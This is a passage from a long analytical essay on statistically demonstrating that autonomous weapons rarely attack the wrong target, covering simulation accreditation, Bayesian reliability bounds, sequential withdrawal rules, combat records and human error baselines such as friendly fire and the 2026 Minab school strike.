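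Engineers have no comparable law for predicting how a neural network will classify a ferry it has never encountered. They can avoid modelling the network by running the real one on simulated images, but any difference between those images and real ones, perhaps even a faint pattern of reflections on a wet hull, may change its classification. The danger is greater if engineers also trained the network on images from the same simulator, because it may have learned features that exist only there. Haugh and colleagues argue that training data need official checks much like those for simulations.

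Testers can also learn more from each live trial by comparing its details, as well as its outcome, with the simulation. If a missile records how strongly a ferry resembled a warship at every moment of its approach, they can compare the whole record with the simulated one. A small mismatch could reveal a flaw long before it caused a wrong attack. But to bound the rate of rare errors from a close match, testers would have to know how often unusually large mismatches occur, and those are rare events too.

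### Who approves a simulation

A DoD instruction that covers all of the department's simulations defines the three terms used in the official process (DoD, 2024). Verification checks that a simulation does what its developers specified. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific use. Accreditation is the official decision that it is acceptable for that use.

For the missile, verification might check that the simulated radar follows the equations the engineers chose. Validation would compare its output with recordings of real ships. An official could then accredit the simulation for one purpose, such as estimating how often the missile hits a moving warship in open water. Using the simulation to estimate how rarely the missile attacks ferries in a strait would require separate evidence and accreditation.

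The manual on operational testing, which took effect in December 2024, makes each armed service's test agency responsible for accrediting simulations. Separate organisations accredit simulations for live-fire testing as the law defines it. The program manager, who is responsible for developing the weapon, arranges the funding and the live tests but doesn't decide on accreditation. For major programs, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reviews the plans and analyses the results itself. It can also waive the rule that a simulation must be accredited before the runs that count.

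Under the instruction, models of foreign forces go through a further check by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has the final say on whether they are valid. The agency can judge a model only against what it knows, so any countermeasure that an opponent has kept hidden will be missing from the simulation.

The test agency has to set its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. The live data must come from conditions that match the simulated ones and cover as much of the weapon's intended use as possible. Where there are no live data, testers can use expert review, comparison with a more detailed model, or studies of how sensitive the results are to each assumption. The manual warns that missing data may prevent accreditation for those conditions.

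These are sensible rules, but they set no numerical limit on disagreement between simulation and reality. The manual also allows "Fermi estimates", rough calculations from educated guesses, when there is nothing better. Such an estimate may be adequate for a weapon's hit rate, but a simulation that experts guess is wrong about one encounter in a hundred can't support a claim that the weapon errs once in a million.

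### The F-35 simulator

The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment is an unusually well-documented example of how long it can take to accredit a simulator, although the F-35 is a piloted fighter and not an autonomous weapon. The simulator combines a model of the aircraft, called "F-35 In-A-Box", with models of weapons, terrain and enemy defences. The test plan required 64 simulated missions against modern threats that outdoor ranges could not provide.

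The live tests came first. Teams flew missions with two, four and eight aircraft against ground equipment that imitated enemy radars. They finished these missions on the Nevada range in September 2019 and the last live missile trial in June 2021.

DOT&E wrote in its report for 2019 that the simulator project had fallen significantly behind schedule but was making good progress. Two years later, DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* gave no official date for the 64 missions. In its 2022 report, DOT&E gave the end of August 2023 as the expected date but considered it at risk.

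The F-35 program's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, and pilots completed all 64 missions that month. According to DOT&E, 22 missions involved defence against cruise missiles, 11 defence against aircraft, and 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies in its models of the F-35, its surroundings, the threats and friendly forces. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the testing would be adequate. By then, manufacturers had built 628 F-35s for the American armed services.

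Sixty-four missions may be enough to show whether an aircraft performs well in its main tasks, but they are far too few to bound the rate of a rare error. Even in a perfect simulator, 64 independent missions without an error would only bound the rate at 4.6% per mission. A simulator with human pilots can't run faster to fit in more missions, because each mission takes as long as a real one.

The accreditation also applied to one version of the aircraft. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, in its fiscal year 2025 report, describes work on a model for the next software version, 30R08. The program had planned three iterations of 30R08 and needed at least thirteen. That year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on the new software, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. A simulator that accurately reproduced the old software could therefore mislead testers about the new one.

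Integration of the new model began in August 2024, and the program planned formal accreditation for early fiscal year 2027 (which began in October 2026). The program had a contract for only one more aircraft model beyond the following release, and DOT&E called this unacceptable. The owner of an autonomous weapon with frequent software updates would face the same problem and would have to budget for new models and live comparisons for as long as the updates continued.

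### Ship defence

The US Navy simulates missile attacks on its ships to estimate the "probability of raid annihilation", the chance that a ship defeats every missile in an attack. The defences include the Phalanx gun and two types of short-range missile. Live tests are dangerous because a target that gets through the defences may hit the ship, so the Navy uses an old destroyer, the former *Paul F. Foster*, which it can operate remotely with nobody aboard.

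GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) reports that this ship has served as a test platform since 2006 and supplies live data that the Navy needs to validate its simulations. The Navy has no clear plan to replace what the ship provides. GAO recommended that the Navy decide whether to maintain the capability, and the Navy partly agreed. A simulation of a close-range attack has to be compared with real close-range attacks, so better computers would not solve this problem.

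The carrier *Gerald R. Ford* illustrates the difficulty. DOT&E reported in 2020 that the Navy had run two of the four tests of the carrier's combat system planned for the remote-controlled ship, and had not provided resources for the system's two remaining phases of testing. In 2022, according to DOT&E, the Navy still had not finished the tests that a 2008 plan had set out for the carrier.

Before the carrier deployed in 2023, DOT&E produced a classified report on the system's performance. DOT&E says it could make only a limited assessment because the Navy had conducted too few live tests against stand-ins for anti-ship missiles. The simulation couldn't make up for the missing tests because the Navy had not finished or accredited it. The carrier returned in January 2024 after a 262-day deployment.

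In its fiscal year 2024 report, DOT&E called the remaining self-defence tests critical to accrediting the simulation. It had earlier estimated that the carrier's operational testing would last through fiscal year 2027. The shortage of live tests therefore delayed accreditation of the simulation meant to compensate for it.

Another limitation is that the raid simulation estimates how often the defences stop an attack, not how often they make catastrophic errors. A ship could stop every missile and still shoot down a passing airliner. To learn about that risk, the Navy would need to simulate civilian and friendly aircraft in realistic numbers and compare the defences' simulated decisions about them with real ones.

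### Missile defence

American missile defences depend on simulation even more heavily, because no one can stage a full-scale attack with long-range missiles. In a typical ground test, the real computers of several radars and launchers receive signals from a simulated attack. This is a good way to find out whether the equipment works together.

DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* lists 22 test events for fiscal year 2025. Judging by the descriptions, crews fired interceptors at targets in only three. In one, a new system on Guam destroyed a medium-range missile with an interceptor of a type used on ships. In two other events, crews tracked real targets but simulated the interception. In December 2024, DOT&E rejected the Missile Defense Agency's overall test plan because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests.

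In 2018 GAO found that the agency had used many models in its operational ground tests from 2015 to 2017 without accrediting them for that purpose, although its own policy required accreditation. GAO also found that the agency didn't tell some decision-makers about the models' limitations.

The simulated enemy missiles had a similar weakness. GAO later reported that defence intelligence agencies had been unable to validate the agency's threat models, in part because they had limited insight into its work, and warned that flaws or bias in the models might go undetected. If a simulated warhead is easier to recognise than a real one, the simulated interception rate will be too high, and extra runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

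GAO also examined the Next Generation Interceptor, a missile under development to defend the United States, and recommended judging its performance with simulations that fully represent the most demanding conditions for an interception. GAO reported that the department agreed with only one of the report's five recommendations.

In its 2025 report, DOT&E says that independent accreditation of the models has become faster. But it repeats a warning it has made since 2021, that adversaries are developing new threats faster than the agency can build test targets and detailed models of them. Nobody has validated the models of debris from an interception, which could matter when one interceptor destroys its target and the next must find a second warhead among the fragments. The agency also has no accredited model of Patriot, the system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

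## Can earlier evidence or combat use supply the missing trials?

An army usually knows more about a new missile than the results of its forty test shots. The developer has built other missiles, engineers have reviewed the design, and an earlier model may have been used in combat. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the trial results.

The sack of dice in the first section was a small example. Nobody has a sack of missiles to count, so an assessor has to state a belief about the failure rate p as a probability distribution, called the prior. Clean trials then change it by Bayes' theorem:

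belief after n clean trials ∝ prior belief × (1 − p)ⁿ

High failure rates lose weight because they make a long clean run unlikely. The result is a probability that the weapon is safe enough.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next one fails is then 1/(n + 2). After forty clean shots, that chance is 1/42, or 2.4%, and the assessor can be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 7.0%, almost the same as the ordinary bound of 7.2%.

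A uniform prior on the missile's error rate is pessimistic, though it may sound neutral. It implies a 50% chance that the missile attacks the wrong target in more than half its shots, and only a 1 in 10,000 chance that it meets a requirement of one error in 10,000 shots. After forty shots without an error, the chance that it meets the requirement is still only 0.4%.

### Even odds of another clean run

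Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean run tells an assessor who brings almost no knowledge to it. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a failure-free period supports only even odds of another equally long one. An assessor would have to observe a billion hours without a failure before expecting even odds of a billion more. For the missile with forty failure-free shots, a uniform prior gives a 51% chance that the next forty will all be failure-free and a 4% chance that the next thousand will be.

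A strong prior belief that a system is reliable can support a lower bound on its error rate, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief rather than on the tests. In one example, an assessor can test a system for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure. She must already believe roughly that before the test starts.

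Littlewood and Strigini also considered a developer's record. If all n products built with a method have succeeded, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last eight missile designs all met their safety requirement would have a 10% chance of failing with the ninth. They thought even this estimate was optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A company that has always recognised ships by their radar echoes may have learned little about building a neural network that uses a camera. The company also may not know that the first eight designs met the requirement, if it never fired enough shots to show it.

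Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject almost twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment and the scoring had become the main limit. They complained that the industry had collected little hard evidence on how well its recommended practices worked. They also said that what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the available evidence, and denied having set a universal limit such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They would put more weight than before on stating how confident an assessor is in each claim.

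### The worst belief that fits the evidence

Few experts can specify a complete probability distribution for a failure rate. If they choose a convenient curve instead, its shape may add assumptions they can't defend, and when the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements that the assessor is willing to defend, such as "I am 99% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 2,000". Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

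Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues work through this example in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Let y be the claimed rate (0.0005) and x the doubt about it (0.01). Before any trials, the worst prior puts 99% of the belief exactly at y and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next use is then

x + y − xy = 0.010495

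This is 21 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To use a figure of one in 1,000 on the same terms, an expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the true rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

Clean trials help quickly at first, because a system that always fails can't pass even one. After 50 clean uses, the worst prior puts the 1% of doubt on a system that fails about once in 50 uses, which is often enough to matter but still compatible with 50 clean uses. The chance of failure on the next use falls to 0.000573, close to the original claim. It never falls below 0.0005, however many clean trials follow, because the assessor made no claim about lower rates.

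She can get below that figure if she assigns some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably do so for a very simple system that engineers have partly proved correct. A timer that disarms a missile might qualify, but software that recognises ships would not. Salako and Muhammad assume that such a classifier always makes some errors, partly because even the best pedestrian detectors have kept making them in large evaluations.

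A strong prior that a car is safe could greatly reduce the test driving needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) uses the RAND study's target, a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than this target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car meets it, instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million.

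The same method works for a missile. Suppose θ is the assessor's starting confidence that the missile's error rate is at most one in a million (ε), and the army wants 95% confidence that it is at most one in 10,000 (p). The worst prior puts the rest of the belief just above p, and the number of clean shots needed is

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

| Starting confidence in one in a million | Clean shots for 95% confidence in one in 10,000 |
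|---|---|
| 10% | about 52,000 |
| 50% | about 30,000 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 94.98% | 40 |

An army that can afford only forty test shots would have to be 94.98% sure before testing, because the shots would raise its confidence by just 0.02 percentage points, to 95%.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that whether a prior is conservative depends on the data, the statistical model and the claim. The worst prior for the next shot isn't necessarily the worst for a whole campaign, so an assessor can't just take the safe figure for one shot and multiply it by the number of shots.

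### Where could a strong prior come from?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence in a car's safety could rest on simple subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, such as one that stops the car. A separate timer and boundary could give similar confidence that a missile will not attack outside its set time and area, but for attacks within those limits, the assessor has to rely on the recognition software.

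The planner could use simulations, tests of the seeker on recorded images and experience with older missiles, but she can count each piece of evidence only once. If the forty shots made her 90% sure, she can't use them again to update that belief. Her prior must also cover wartime use, not just the test range, including the chance that the opponent has a countermeasure it has never shown. If she thinks that chance is 10%, she can't be 94.98% sure of an error rate of one in a million.

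British regulators faced a dispute over starting beliefs when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be made. The regulators accepted the software at that level based on evidence about its design and production. Extensive testing after licensing supported the figure of one in 1,000.

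The regulators had made the requirement easier to meet, and it was lenient enough for later tests to check. An army could also make its requirement easier to meet by restricting a missile to waters with few ferries, but commanders might then find the missile less useful.

### Arguments that combine several kinds of evidence

An assurance case sets out all the reasons for trusting a system in one written argument. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019), a briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes it as a structured argument that a system is dependable enough to field in a particular setting. Tate insists that it needs both evidence and argument, since "a pile of evidence is not an argument".

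The top claim for a missile might be that it will attack no more than one civilian vessel in a planned campaign. That claim would rest on narrower claims about the recognition software, the boundary, the timer and the expected traffic, each with its own evidence. Writing these down lets a critic see which claims have weak support and whether any two depend on the same assumption.

Tate lists the usual sources of evidence as exhaustive testing, mathematical proof, planned experiments, monitors that watch the system as it runs, and trained human operators. He argues that autonomy weakens this evidence because there are too many situations to test, and testers can't assume that a machine that works in two similar situations will also work in the ones between them. Monitors also make the system more complex.

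His main remedy is evidence about how the machine reaches its decisions, because good reasons for a decision may also apply in situations that nobody tested. He cites an analysis of a self-steering car program that almost ignored the road surface and steered by features that marked the areas outside the road. This may work well on ordinary roads, but an engineer who knows how the program steers can predict where it might fail. For a missile, engineers would want to know whether the software recognises a warship by its hull and guns or by the grey sea that surrounded most warships in the training images.

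Combining evidence helps less than people often expect, because two arguments can share a weakness. Suppose one argument for a missile's safety rests on range trials and another on simulation, but both use the same list of civilian vessels. If there is a 5% chance that the list omits an important kind of vessel, the chance that all the arguments are wrong remains at least 5%, however many more are based on the same list.

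Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded in 1993 that a good development record followed by a long clean test justifies more confidence than either does alone, though not dramatically more. To account for doubtful assumptions, they suggested cautiously supposing that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. By that rule, a missile whose safety depends on an assumption with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected failure rate of at least 1%, however small the rate would be if the assumption were true.

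### Fielding a few weapons first

If nobody can show beforehand that a weapon is safe enough, an army can field a small number, watch what happens and field more if all goes well. Waymo built its record in roughly this way.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) formalise this practice mathematically. They calculate the probability of no accidents over a limited period instead of trying to prove a very low failure rate. For example, a company might want a 90% chance that its cars cause no accident during the next year. The "confidence horizon" is the amount of further use for which the risk stays acceptable. Safe use extends this horizon, but a fast-growing fleet reaches it sooner.

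With a uniform prior on the error rate, a clean record supports predictions about only a few more shots. After N shots without an error, the chance that the next m are also error-free is (N + 1)/(N + m + 1). For that chance to be at least 95%, m can be only about 5% of N. After 100 error-free shots, an army could plan on five more before checking again.

At that pace, it would take about 90 stages to reach 10,000 shots. With a 5% risk at each stage, the chance of at least one wrong attack along the way is 99%. A better prior would allow longer stages and reduce the total risk.

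Stopping use after the first wrong attack does limit how many disasters a bad weapon causes. If a missile errs once in a hundred shots and an army fires 10,000 before anyone examines the results, it should expect a hundred wrong attacks. If the army stops at the first, there is only that one, plus any that occur before the report arrives.

### A rule for withdrawing a weapon

Stopping at the first error would also remove many acceptable weapons from service, since even a missile that errs once in 10,000 shots will eventually err. A sequential test, of the kind the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets an army reassess a weapon after every shot and still limit how often it withdraws an acceptable one.

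Suppose the army accepts an error rate of one in 10,000 and wants to detect a rate of one in 1,000. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. A wrong attack is ten times as likely at the worse rate, so each one adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the score. Each clean shot subtracts 0.0009. The army withdraws the missile if the score reaches ln 20, or 3.0. This happens if there are two wrong attacks in about the first 1,800 shots, three in the first 4,300, or four in the first 6,900.

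A missile that errs once in 10,000 shots has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that score, however long it serves. One that errs once in 1,000 will reach it, but detecting the higher error rate this way takes two to four wrong attacks on average.

These figures depend on investigators finding the wrong attacks. If they find only half, the worse missile will make 12 to 21 wrong attacks on average before the army withdraws it. If they find only a third, the score tends to fall over time, and the missile may stay in service indefinitely.

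Investigators also have to work out what caused each wrong attack and record what kind of failure it was. A weapon's log must not record a miss and an attack on a ferry as the same event. Salako and Muhammad studied a car's safety monitor, which can fail by either raising a false alarm or missing a danger. After a very long clean run and then one failure, an assessor who kept the two kinds separate could need about a thousand times as many further clean decisions to regain her confidence as one who had recorded only "a failure".

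Some decisions are hard to score. If the car's monitor brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. If a missile ignores a vessel that then sails away, the army may never learn whether the vessel was a ferry or a warship.

The software has to stay the same too. Salako and Muhammad apply their results only between major updates or changes in the surroundings. Repairs can also be slow to improve reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

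A good record can slow the response to a new countermeasure. After 10,000 clean shots the score stands at −9, so withdrawal takes six wrong attacks in quick succession instead of two. The army can avoid this by never letting the score fall below zero, but then bad luck will trigger the withdrawal of even a good missile if it serves long enough. Neither version would trigger withdrawal in time if the opponent saved the countermeasure for one large battle.

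### What combat records contain

A war can supply far more trials than a test range. An army that fires 10,000 cheap drones a month will fire 30,000 in three months, and it would have fired them anyway. If none makes a wrong attack, that is enough to bound the rate of wrong attacks at one in 10,000. The civil safety standard IEC 61508 includes guidance on how much failure-free use can count as evidence for existing software, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The Pentagon likewise plans to expand systems based partly on their performance in combat.

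Drones in Ukraine that steer themselves over the last stretch to the target are the most relevant recent case. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An improvement that large is plausible, because jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact and these drones no longer need it. But such round ranges are estimates. A measured rate would come with the number of flights, how they were chosen and what counted as a hit. These details matter even more for a maker's figure, since the maker can choose which flights to count.

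Even an exact hit rate would not show how often the drones attack the wrong thing. In most of these drones, a pilot picks the target on a screen before the software takes over. Such flights test whether the software can stay on a target, not whether it can choose one by itself. They are trials of the catastrophic error only if the software could switch to something else.

A clean combat record is weaker evidence when some errors go unseen. If investigators would notice a share s of wrong attacks, then n shots with none recorded bound the error rate at about 3/(sn). For the 30,000 drone shots, the bound is one in 5,000 if investigators would notice half of wrong attacks, but only one in 100 if they would notice 1%. The army has to estimate s from something other than the clean record, and s may be low where the wreckage lies behind enemy lines.

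The record is also specific to the place and opponent it came from. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems, proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. Under that approach, thousands of flights against vehicles in open country would provide almost no evidence about the failure rate against ships in a strait. A record can even go out of date before an army has finished compiling it. Russian jamming, for example, made the Excalibur shell's early hit rate obsolete within six weeks.

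Monitoring can still limit how much harm a weapon does after fielding, provided that the army notices the errors and is willing to stop using the weapon. If a missile sinks a neutral ferry, withdrawing that type of missile protects other ferries from it, but it can't undo the first sinking or its consequences, which may include drawing another government into the war.

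## Can a weapon be shown to err less often than soldiers do?

Soldiers attack the wrong targets too, so an autonomous weapon could make catastrophic engagement errors and still be an improvement on them. A government that cannot show that its weapon almost never errs might instead try to show that the weapon errs less often than soldiers would in the same situations.

### The argument and its critics

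The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case for judging weapons this way. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he proposes that armed robots could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than soldiers do. The robots would still make mistakes, but if they made fewer than soldiers do, fewer civilians would die. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) gives one of his examples, in which a robot aircraft finds a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. The aircraft holds its fire and later attacks another tank in a more remote place.

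Arkin later replied in IEEE Spectrum to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. He argued against banning these weapons before research has shown whether they could protect civilians better, and said that if they can, there may even be a moral imperative to use them. More recently, David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute has argued that well-designed autonomous weapons with suitable controls will "enhance the ethical use of force".

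Part of Arkin's case is that emotions lead people to behave badly. ASIS International also cites a US Army survey in which troops who were angry, anxious or grieving were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians. A robot would not act out of anger. But the Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were not acting out of anger either, and a machine without emotions can still mistake a ferry for a warship. Removing one cause of human error helps only if the machine adds fewer errors than it prevents.

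Some critics object to autonomous weapons whatever their error rate. They hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person, or that nobody could fairly be held responsible when it kills the wrong person. Evidence about error rates cannot settle those objections, though for some people, saving enough lives might outweigh them.

Even on Arkin's terms, a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. If a weapon errs half as often per attack as soldiers do, but is so cheap and convenient that an army attacks three times as often, the number of wrong attacks rises by 50%.

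A third option is a soldier who uses the same sensors and software but makes the final decision. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) examines how armed forces could use artificial intelligence to protect civilians. For example, software might warn a pilot that a target looks like a school. If such software works, an autonomous weapon has to err less often than soldiers who use it, and they may be much harder to beat than soldiers without it.

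All these comparisons need a human baseline, the rate at which soldiers make the same error in comparable situations. Developers of driverless cars can use national records of deaths and miles driven. The evidence on soldiers comes from laboratory experiments, friendly-fire statistics and counts of civilian deaths.

### Friendly fire

Friendly-fire statistics usually give the share of an army's casualties that its own side caused. In 1982 the US Army historian Charles Shrader estimated that this share was below 2% in twentieth-century wars. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24%. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1993 that the 2% estimate for earlier wars was much too low.

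The jump does not show that American soldiers had become more careless, because the share is a fraction of the army's own casualties, and Iraqi forces killed few Americans. If they had killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have been 3% of the total. Better detection also raised the share, because the depleted uranium rounds fired by American tanks left traces that helped investigators identify vehicles hit by their own side.

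The war with Iran that began in February 2026 produced another misleading percentage. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake on 1 March, during Iranian air attacks. All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the error. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

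It is less clear who fired. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter fired the three missiles. Whether a fighter pilot or a missile crew on the ground fired matters for a baseline, because they have different information and different amounts of time to decide.

Gordon (2026) reports in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* that Iran shot down another F-15E in April. Friendly fire therefore caused three of these four losses, but the share is that high only because Iran hit so few aircraft. Gordon also reports that people familiar with an initial review blame another American fighter for the loss of an F-16 on 4 December. US Central Command says the cause is still under investigation, so this case should not yet be counted as a confirmed error.

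To compare soldiers' error rate with a weapon's, analysts would need the number of friendly aircraft that crews examined and could have fired at. Armed forces do not publish that number, so friendly-fire shares cannot serve as a baseline.

### Experiments on the decision to shoot

In experiments, the rate of mistaken shootings has a clear denominator, the number of unarmed people shown to participants. In a common laboratory task devised by the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues, participants see photographs of men holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and must press "shoot" or "don't shoot" in less than a second. In a 2007 study, police officers were better than civilians at telling armed men from unarmed ones.

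The error rate depends heavily on the study's design. In an early study, Correll's team shortened the time limit from 850 to 630 milliseconds so that participants would make more mistakes. That was sensible for comparing groups of people, but the overall error rate then partly reflects the time limit the researchers chose.

More realistic experiments have the same problem. In a study published in 2020, Paul Taylor tested 306 American police officers in a firearms simulator. In some scenarios, a man suddenly drew a phone, and the share of officers who shot him depended on what the dispatcher had told them. About 28% shot him if the dispatcher had said nothing about what he was holding, 62% if the dispatcher had wrongly mentioned a gun, and 6% if the dispatcher had mentioned a phone.

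Fear also affects how often people err. In a Dutch experiment, Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had 36 police officers respond to suspects on a screen who either fired a gun or surrendered. When a device shot small plastic bullets at the officers, they shot more of the surrendering suspects.

These experiments show what makes people err, but the error rates they measure are too high to use as a standard for weapons. The experiments use ambiguous, hurried situations because errors are common in them. A weapon that attacked 5% of unarmed people would err less often than the officers who shot 28% of the time, but it would still be intolerable on an ordinary street. Soldiers at sea or in the air also make very different decisions from a police officer facing one man at close range.

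### Counting civilian harm

Larry Lewis, co-author of *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, has done much of the work on civilian casualties that bears on autonomous weapons. His 2018 report for CNA brought evidence from recent military operations to a debate that had been mostly theoretical. Many governments thought the main safeguard was a person who decides whether to pull the trigger. Lewis called this "too narrow", according to CNA, and recommended judging the whole process by its outcomes, especially civilian casualties.

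Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* summarises a talk in which Lewis described two failed missions as evidence that people are fallible, and suggested that autonomous systems could reduce friendly fire and civilian casualties. The two failures don't establish how often people err.

An earlier study by Lewis, using classified records from Afghanistan for 2010 and 2011, found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. People made the decisions in both cases, since pilots controlled the drones remotely. There is therefore no single human error rate, even within one war. A new weapon might do better than the drone crews and still be several times worse than the crews of the other aircraft.

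Public counts of civilian harm seldom allow even that comparison. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to American operations in 2025, all from three air strikes in Yemen. It does not give the total number of strikes there, so readers cannot calculate a rate per strike.

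The death count is also uncertain. The report's table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured in a strike near Saada, but the text reverses the two figures. If the text is right, the year's total falls to 132. The units involved did not interview witnesses or visit any of the three sites, and 15 other incidents in Yemen were still under assessment. The monitoring group Airwars counted at least 258 civilian deaths in Yemen, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). On that count, the official figure covers at most 59% of the deaths.

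Corrections can take many years. The same official report adds eight deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018. Zahn (2026) argues in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military has still not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

Civilian deaths are also a different measure from wrong attacks, because a strike on a lawful target can kill civilians nearby, and an attack on the wrong building might kill nobody.

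The Pentagon's capacity to investigate civilian harm has shrunk. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives of its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, and had stopped funding a data system due to start in October 2025. The Inspector General warned that the department might not comply with a policy that federal law requires. The Intercept (2026) reports that the top American commander in the Iran war told Congress that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Fewer investigators will probably find fewer errors, so the measured human error rate could fall even if soldiers err as often as before.

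### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate human error from machine error. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on interviews with officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from Senator Reed's office, cites a toll of at least 175.

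The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

Staff then entered the site into Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps commanders plan attacks. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir says it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

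As far as is known, the missiles hit the places people had aimed them at. An autonomous weapon that relied on the same database would probably have made the same attack, while one that could recognise a playground might not have attacked. The strike should count in the human baseline only if the autonomous weapon would replace the part of the process that went wrong.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If Minab was the only wrong attack among 1,000, the observed error rate was one in 1,000, which is compatible with true rates from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. Minab may not have been the only wrong attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that United Nations investigators also examined a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people.

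The choice of unit changes the result here too. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) reports that the US used more than 10,000 munitions in Iran, so the two Tomahawks were fewer than one in 5,000. That is a different rate over a different period, and comparing it with a weapon's errors per target would be wrong.

In October 2026, Pentagon officials intended to withhold the Minab report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would compel its release. A published report might explain this error well, but calculating a baseline error rate would also require investigating the other attacks as closely, including those nobody complained about.

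### How many decisions would a comparison take?

Suppose soldiers make ten wrong attacks in every 10,000 engagement decisions and a weapon makes five. The testers want no more than a 5% chance of declaring the weapon better if it is really only as good as soldiers (the significance level). They also want an 80% chance of detecting its advantage (the power).

Let pₕ be the soldiers' error rate and p_w the weapon's. If the testers know pₕ exactly, the number of independent trials they need is about

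n = [(1.645√pₕ + 0.84√p_w) / (pₕ − p_w)]²

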